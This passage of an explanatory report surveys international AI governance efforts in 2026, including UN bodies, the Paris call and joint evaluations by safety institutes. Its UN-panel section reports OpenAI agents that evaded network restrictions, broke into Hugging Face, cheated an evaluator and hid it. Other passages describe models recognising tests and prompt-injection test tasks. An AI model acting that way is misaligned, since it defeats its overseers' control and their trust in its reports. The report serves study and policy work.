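The third request would do the most to curb racing, because a rival can't rely on a promise of restraint unless someone can check it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the signatories asked UN members only to explore the idea, and the two countries with the most advanced AI industries hadn't joined them.

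Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders chose the wrong target. He argued that governments are losing control of the companies more than of the technology, cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already use European law and computer-crime law against developers. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end reckless behaviour.

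Spielkamp is right that existing law offers a faster route, at least for harms that have already happened. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove if an agent broke into a system while its developer was trying to test something else. Enforcement in Europe and America also wouldn't reach a developer that operates entirely in China. The two approaches therefore cover different problems, and a government could pursue both.

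### Can a government support both texts?

Five G20 members clearly supported both the Call and the Carolina Principles: Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU. South Africa may be a sixth. Its president signed the Call, and Lutnick said the whole G20 had endorsed the principles. But President Trump had announced in November 2025 that he wouldn't invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, and the principles express only the views of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Spain also signed the Call, but it regularly attends G20 meetings as a guest and isn't a member in its own right.

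These governments could require testing before release and still follow the Carolina Principles, because an AI agent that escapes from a test and hacks a stranger's computer is a fair example of a problem that existing law doesn't adequately address. They would have to consider the downsides of delay, which are a reason to keep the tests short but don't rule them out.

Both texts also support standards, but they propose different methods. The G20 ministers promoted international standards written by specialist standards organisations, and wanted voluntary, industry-led standards early in a technology's development. The leaders behind the Call wanted governments and regional bodies to coordinate common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. A standard written by industry could fit both approaches if governments later required companies to meet it.

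The proposed institution is harder to reconcile with the G20 text. In the US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement Pillars*, issued with the principles, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology while allowing for international discussions. Exploring an institution fits that description, but giving it the power to verify what happens inside a country's laboratories would go well beyond discussion, unless each country accepted it voluntarily.

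The texts are therefore compatible mainly because both are vague. The governments that drafted them wanted quite different things. Members that supported both have put off choosing between them, but would have to choose if the UN began to negotiate a real institution.

### The American objection to global control

On 22 September, the day after the Call launched, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," and added that his government would watch the technology closely and maintain its lead safely and responsibly. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported the speech.

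One of the main reasons Trump's officials give for this position is growth. Kratsios told the G20 that the United States wanted "more growth and innovation around the world", and officials count the benefits people miss while waiting for a technology as a real loss. They also argue that governments have dealt with new technologies before. Kratsios said policymakers shouldn't treat each one as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", because existing laws and specialist regulators can handle most of the harm.

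The remaining reason is sovereignty. American officials want each country to make its own rules, and they don't trust some of the governments that would help run a global system. In Paris in 2025, Vance said the United States would work with partners but not with authoritarian regimes that used AI for censorship and surveillance. A UN institution would probably include such regimes.

The argument about existing regulators works well for medical devices or cars, which specialist agencies already test. It works less well for a general-purpose model that can both write medical advice and hack a website, because no existing agency is clearly responsible for it. National law alone also can't protect a country from a model that is developed and run abroad, as Australia found.

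The US government's own conduct also complicates the appeal to sovereignty. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreigners, including close allies in Europe, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration evidently accepts that some AI is dangerous enough to restrict across borders, but it wants to make those decisions itself. That leaves other countries with little say over restrictions that affect them, so their leaders may want an international institution partly to protect their own sovereignty.

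At the General Assembly, Macron acknowledged that a race was under way and said France intended to take part in it. But he said countries should learn to audit AI models themselves so they don't have to rely on "a handful of private actors". He thought every region should have its own computing power and models and be able to independently examine the systems it uses.

### The UN Global Dialogue

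The UN's forum for these arguments is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states promised to start it when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a wide-ranging agreement on technology, in September 2024. The signatories of the Paris summit statement repeated the promise five months later. In August 2025, the General Assembly established the Dialogue and an international scientific panel on AI. It scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

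At the Dialogue, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners exchange experience on matters such as safety, human rights, and how to help poorer countries build their own expertise. They don't negotiate rules. The co-chairs summarise the discussion afterwards. The General Assembly limited the Dialogue to non-military AI.

Its main strength is that every UN member can take part, including the many countries outside the G20 and the early summits, so it has to cover a wide range of concerns. In the General Assembly debate of September 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, focused on the danger that AI would deepen inequality. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, criticised big technology companies for promoting a race without ethical limits and for bypassing the UN. These are all AI governance concerns, but only part of what the two presidents want would make frontier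 models safer.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go beyond dialogue, and in the same debate he called for work towards an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He had also welcomed the Call for Control and urged member states to explore the institution it proposes, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But member states decide whether to create such a body, and the American position makes agreement among all of them unlikely for now.

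### The Paris call of November 2026

On 9 November, Macron brought together a smaller group of about 50 people in Paris and online, including government leaders, AI company executives and researchers. The meeting followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, where the leaders' public conclusions on AI had focused on protecting children. It produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch foreign ministry published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This is a different text from the 2025 Paris summit statement.

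Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, named the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The four research or campaign groups were LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. All the governments except France's had already backed the Call for Control.

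Macron wrote afterwards that he had secured "commitments from everyone" on three priorities, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries did not sign the text. BetaKit noted that China, Google and Meta hadn't signed either. Of the six companies that joined the White House Accord in September, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris.

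The signatories went into more detail than those of any earlier declaration. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out who promised what:

| Who | Main promises |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers together | Create a common framework for evaluating models; put results that aren't sensitive in a public repository; strengthen early warnings and incident reports |
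| Developers | Disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate them; build ways to interrupt them; strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |

The evaluations would focus especially on hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, all dangers that the 2025 Paris summit statement had left out. Macron hosted both meetings, and he hadn't given up on French AI in the meantime. The break-ins of 2026 most likely explain the change, since he wrote that events had already shown that AI poses real risks to collective security.

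Two of the promises directly address what went wrong in Australia. OpenAI took twelve weeks to report its agent's intrusion there, and an early-warning system could shorten such delays if it came with a deadline. A common format for publishing test results would let officials compare models without relying on each developer's description. The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. This is vaguer than the institution in the Call for Control, and so perhaps easier for companies to accept.

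The French presidency presented the text as the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Companies had made safety commitments at Seoul in a separate document. In Paris they signed the same text as governments, which makes it easier to see what each side owes the other. Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement, so outsiders have no deadline for judging whether the promises have failed.

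Japan and Britain indicated what kind of cooperation they prefer. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan wanted countries to share more about how they assess risks, but stressed that they could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. Neither position conflicts with the text. Burnham may be holding back because he wants to broker a global agreement of his own at the G20 in 2027.

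### The next G20 summits

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, neither of which has signed the Call for Control or the Paris call. But it decides by consensus, so either country can block a text. G20 leaders will meet at Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December 2026, when the United States plans to present the Carolina Principles for formal adoption.

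If the G20 adopted the principles at Doral, Burnham's task would be harder but not impossible. American officials could argue that the G20 had already settled on existing laws and voluntary cooperation, but Burnham could answer that the principles allow new rules for new problems and encourage international standards. He would have the most room to negotiate over testing methods and incident reports, which a government can accept without handing power to an international body.

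## How do scientists from different countries inform AI policy?

Governments that disagree about AI policy may still agree on what researchers know about AI. Unlike a political agreement, a scientific assessment doesn't commit them to any action. Experts set out what the evidence supports, how sure they are and where they disagree. A government can accept, for example, that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, and still prefer voluntary testing to a law. Governments give up little by accepting such findings, and they gain information, since most have few people who can assess a frontier model themselves.

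Scientists from different countries inform AI policy best when they provide evidence without recommending policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI declined to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. In the World Internet Conference's 2025 report, by contrast, contributors recommended a UN-centred system of AI governance and linked export controls to a "zero-sum game mindset", so the American government could hardly have endorsed the report, even if its science was sound.

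Four groups do most of this work on frontier AI:

| Group | Convened by | Who takes part | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Over 100 experts, including nominees of 29 countries | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries | Mainly research priorities |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | A non-profit organisation | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Yes |
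| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | 40 experts from 37 countries | No |

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on them. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have each nominated a member.

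The nominees give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to change. Governments have much more control over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. A country named in the AI report therefore took part in it but may not agree with every sentence.

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, for which China nominated an adviser. American officials commented on drafts, then declined to support the final version and did not explain why. An assessment can therefore lose a government's support even if it makes no recommendations. The loss was mostly symbolic, since many of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft.

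The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI was still improving quickly but unevenly. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The report found good evidence that criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI. Several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing had also become less reliable because models could more often distinguish tests from real use.

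The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first.

The International AI Safety Report also records what experts dispute. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others expect lower employment and wages. Nobody knows whether AI will help hackers more than defenders. For progress up to 2030, the report presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It is firmer about loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concludes that AI systems at the time of writing weren't capable of this, though they were improving in relevant abilities.

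### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of the safety research that scientists think the world needs most. Singapore published the first version in 2025 and held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. The contributors included people from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the 2025 text using the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments.

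They sort the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once in use, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The most urgent problems include:

- **Misuse.** Researchers need harder tests of what AI can do for hackers, and faster ways to repair the weaknesses it finds.
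- **Open-weight models.** These are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Because users can strip out safeguards, researchers want ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that nobody can easily train it back in.
- **Models that resist oversight.** Tests have to work even when a model recognises them. Developers also use AI to supervise other AI, and someone has to check the supervisor.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

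The contributors argue that rivals can share much of this work without losing much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards, because an accident can make people afraid of the whole technology. Likewise, an AI company wins few customers by having a good test of whether a model helps terrorists, but an attack would hurt the entire industry. The contributors suggest sharing risk thresholds, evaluation methods, risk-management standards and some verification tools, but not sensitive intellectual property.

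The comparison with aviation fits tests better than training methods. A company that discovered how to make agents follow instructions more reliably might well keep the technique secret, because it would also be a commercial advantage: the contributors call unreliability a leading obstacle to the use of agents. Aircraft makers also work under regulators who can ground their planes. The contributors acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use those methods.

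Sharing discoveries could still make racing less attractive because it speeds up safety research for everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more outspoken. The non-profit Safe AI Forum brings together senior scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from China. They first met in England in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

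Some scientists from different countries jointly recommend policies to governments, which the International AI Safety Report does not do. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for a global system to deal with AI that escapes human control. Coinlive's *Contingency Plans Needed If Humans Lose Control of AI* quotes their warning that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control" such advanced AI.

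These statements are good evidence that leading Chinese scientists share the worry about loss of control, which some people dismiss as a Western preoccupation. They are weaker evidence of what either government would accept, because the participants speak only for themselves. People who attend such meetings are also probably more worried than most of their colleagues.

### The UN scientific panel

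The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI alongside the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). They serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. Their task is to write a yearly report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects, but military AI is outside their remit. The UN doesn't review or approve their findings.

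Bengio leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Ressa said the members include a finding only if it has broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This rule makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it may keep out new evidence that experts haven't had time to agree on.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its members first met. The panel found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some already violate them. It also covered subjects that the International AI Safety Report mostly leaves out, such as child safety and neglected languages. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".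 The panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but little evidence of how well they work.

#### The brief on loss of control

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It summarises what happened between May and July. During cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

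The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide it. A company can fix a badly isolated test network in weeks, but nobody yet knows how to train an agent that reliably keeps to its developers' goals.

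The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people stopped it. It arguably met the panel's definition while it lasted, though the panel calls it a warning of one possible route to loss of control. The panel didn't estimate how likely a severe case is, but it said that stopping the agents involved doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

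### Has this work changed policy?

The best-documented change is the creation of the UN panel. In September 2024 an earlier group of UN advisers recommended the panel and the Global Dialogue, and member states wrote them into the Global Digital Compact that same month, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, then contributed money or other support. The experts' advice clearly changed a UN text, but it led to more advice and discussion rather than a rule for developers.

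Experts had a more direct effect on law in California. In 2025 a group of academics that the governor had convened recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and legislators wrote versions of all three into SB 53. The group had the advantage of advising a government that could pass a law and was already considering one. Two of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

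International assessments have had less obvious effects. The first International AI Safety Report was meant to inform the 2025 Paris summit and appeared less than two weeks before it, yet the summit statement contained little about safety. The UN brief came out on the same day as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed them together, WAM (2026) reported, but the leaders had presumably settled their text by then. Effects on budgets are even harder to trace. Britain's extra £500 million for AI safety and security came after all these reports but also after the break-ins, so the reports may not have prompted it.

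The assessments may have changed what diplomats talk about. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants said the UN panel's report had extended the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Priorities still differ, however, despite the shared evidence. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Geneva meeting in July, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. At the meeting, the American representative emphasised adoption and growth.

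Governments and their supporters can also emphasise the findings they like. China Daily highlighted the International AI Safety Report's mention of China's own safety framework, and Fudan University's commentary praised the UN panel for recognising Chinese open-weight models.

### Overlap, speed and independence

The four groups share so many people that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio leads two of them, sits on the Singapore steering committee and attends the Dialogues. Russell, Yao and Zhang take part in three. The Singapore contributors also drew on the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly.

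The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, was narrowed to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work. The two still overlap, because the panel's first brief was about one of those risks. Some repetition is useful because the groups differ in how certain they sound, and an official who had read only one of them could easily come away too alarmed or too relaxed. The Singapore contributors wrote that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", while the UN panel called the extent of that risk poorly understood.

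Yearly reports are also slow for this subject. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between annual editions. The International AI Safety Report's team responded by publishing two short updates between the report's first two editions. The UN panel published its brief only two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but had to release it unedited.

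Critics also question who takes part. The Singapore contributors came from only 13 countries. The UN panel is much broader, but Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* in July 2026 that its preliminary report didn't establish the panel's independence. The panel's named donors are three rich countries and a foundation, UN agencies supplied staff, and one member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business. The panel says its drafting staff take instructions on content only from its members. Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave out many of the people who understand frontier AI best.

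Dependence on company data is the hardest problem to fix. The UN panel acknowledges that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Its own brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, which OpenAI had engaged. If neither company had disclosed anything, the panel would probably have had nothing to assess. Guterres has encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, and the Singapore contributors want secure ways for outsiders to examine models. But none of the four groups can compel a company to hand over its records, so they depend on companies to share them voluntarily or on governments with the legal power to demand them.

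## What do government AI safety institutes do together?

Some governments have set up technical bodies to test AI models so they don't have to rely on what developers choose to publish. Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. Nine countries and the EU now belong to an international network of such bodies, which compare methods and have run three joint testing exercises.

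### How an institute tests a model

An institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, but it can test an open-weight model without permission. One open-weight model the American institute assessed in 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American institute in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

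Staff then give the model tasks in a controlled environment. In a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, for example, the model gets a command line and a limit on how much text it can process. Staff also read transcripts of the attempts to check whether a failure came from a broken tool rather than a lack of skill.

Test results go to the developer, which may fix the problems found, and to other parts of government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 American evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from several agencies take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. The public hears about only some of this work. In April 2026, Britain's institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments then wanted to learn from the institute's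 methods, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### Budgets, staff and powers

| Country | Host of the institute | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Central government | About £66 million a year |
| United States | NIST, the federal standards agency | About $10 million a year |
| Canada | Industry ministry | CA$50 million over five years |
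| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
| Australia | Industry ministry | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Japan | A public agency for information technology | About 23 staff |

The British figure, from Mint's *AI oversight*, is about three times the American, Canadian, Singaporean and Australian budgets combined. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American figure probably understates what the United States spends on testing, because it leaves out experts on loan from other agencies.

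None of these six institutes can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The Trump administration, not its testing body, decided to hold back new models earlier in 2026. Within the network, only the EU's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a developer that doesn't comply.

### The network and its mission

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had backed the plan in Seoul but take part only through the EU.

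The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement: research, testing, shared guidance, and helping more countries take part. The statement qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share a result it would rather keep. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

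### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which observers took as a sign that it would leave bias and free speech to others. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) noted the pattern in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. In October 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

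The network's new name arguably describes its work better than the old one, because its joint exercises had always been about how to measure AI. But the official reasons for the new name also show a change in priorities. In 2024, members wrote about minimising harm and sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, presents testing mainly as a way to build the public trust that AI adoption needs.

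The American changes go further. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The examples don't include loss of control, although the centre's researchers have written about agents that cheat in evaluations.

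CAISI is both a partner of the other institutes and an advocate for American industry. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. These aims don't make its technical work any worse, and American membership matters because most frontier developers are American. But other members have reason to ask whether a proposed standard would improve testing or mainly benefit American companies.

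### The first two joint exercises

The network ran its first exercise in October and November 2024 to find out whether different institutes would get the same results from the same model. American, British and Singaporean testers tried Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension. The tests were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but the members accepted this because they mainly wanted to compare methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores out of 100:

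| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams' mathematics results differed because of small technical choices. The teams had set different limits on how long the model could reason, and their software extracted its final answers differently. They found these causes only by sharing code and reading transcripts together.

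The gap in reading scores came from the prompts, which the teams wrote differently to see how much this affected the results. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. Both approaches are valid, because basic prompts show what a model does for an ordinary user and refined prompts show what it can do for an expert. But if governments ever attach legal duties to a capability threshold, a nine-point difference could put the same model above the threshold in one country and below it in another.

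American testers also ran a third test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. These results prompted the second exercise, published in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The exercise mainly tested whether safeguards hold in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, with a smaller part on cybersecurity. In Swahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

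### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

#### Fraud and leaks

Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The testers didn't name the models. They used simulated tools, so that no agent could do real damage, and three kinds of task:

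- **Harmful requests.** The user asks for something like a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
- **Hidden instructions.** The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent reads tells it to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction.
- **Risky but innocent requests.** The user asks the agent to post some tweets, for example, and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask first.

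Human annotators marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other AI models marked the attempts too, to show whether AI could replace the human judges. The ranges below run from the lowest language to the highest:

| Model | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, larger and closed | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks |
| B, smaller and open-weight | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks |
| C, large and closed | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 15–36% |
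| D, smaller and open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 23–41% |

These pass rates are far below those in the second exercise, where models answered questions without using tools and passed up to 99% of the time in some categories. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Agents also failed if they refused or bungled a harmless task, so a fail didn't always mean that an agent had done something dangerous. Bungling was common, with agents failing to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

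Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The smaller agent did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. Canada's team found that the agents often started a harmful action in Farsi but couldn't work the translated tools well enough to finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, which is a good reason to repeat such tests with each new generation of models.

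The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so automatic marking is least reliable in languages that already get little attention from testers.

#### Hacking

Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two openly released models on 119 practice hacking tasks, ten times each under the standard settings, and then varied one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost none. The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far worse on a set of 40 professional-level tasks than on the other 79.

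Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in the analysis but Model F in the summary. Faults in the test machines also occurred in 13% to 40% of failed tasks, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

Repeating the tests mattered a great deal because results varied between attempts. On the easier set, about half of the tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and five attempts gave nearly as reliable a result as ten. The fraud and leaks tests ran only once for each model and language, so small differences between languages on those tests mean little.

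#### Did the testers agree?

The third exercise doesn't show whether institutes had become better at reproducing each other's results. Singapore ran the main fraud and leaks tests alone, while France and South Korea tried variations with other models or settings. The hacking teams agreed on a common baseline but divided up the variations, and Seah and colleagues don't compare their scores side by side as the pilot did.

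The human annotators disagreed about whether an agent could safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some marked doubtful cases as pass or fail while others left them out. The larger agent's pass rate in English also differs between the chapters on individual languages, at 57% in Canada's and 60% in France's.

### Who does the work?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of what each member did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

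A lack of money alone doesn't explain this, since Canada is rich. Both countries may have preferred to contribute languages and analysis, and the records can't show whether they had a choice. Either way, an institute that has never run the tests itself will find it harder to check someone else's results or to investigate a risk that matters mainly in its own country. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the exercise to lead.

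They found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The network has since concentrated on written guidance.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published a list of points on which its members agreed, along with questions they hadn't settled. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should:

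- decide what a test is for before designing it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its everyday performance, and adjust the settings to match;
- check transcripts for faults, and report how uncertain the results are;
- report each evaluation separately, with main findings that a non-specialist can follow;
- consider different languages and cultures.

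Several of these points answer problems from the joint exercises. The pilot's reading scores, for instance, showed how much a result depends on how hard the testers push the model. The members turned the principles into their first full guidance document by July 2026, when they met in Seoul, and wrote it to complement American guidance from NIST. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes how three members tried to answer open questions:

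| Open question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators with little time or money test first? | France: start from the decision that the result will inform, run light tests, and go deeper only if they show something |
| How much should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that would help someone build weapons, hack or get around safeguards |
| How should they test a whole AI system rather than just the model? | Singapore: copy real conditions, and judge how the system reached a result as well as the result itself |

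Members also haven't agreed whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would happen, or how flexible a standard report form should be. The agreed list doesn't cover what a government should do when a model does badly. The institutes are building a common way to measure danger, but each government still decides how much danger to accept.

### Closer work between pairs of countries

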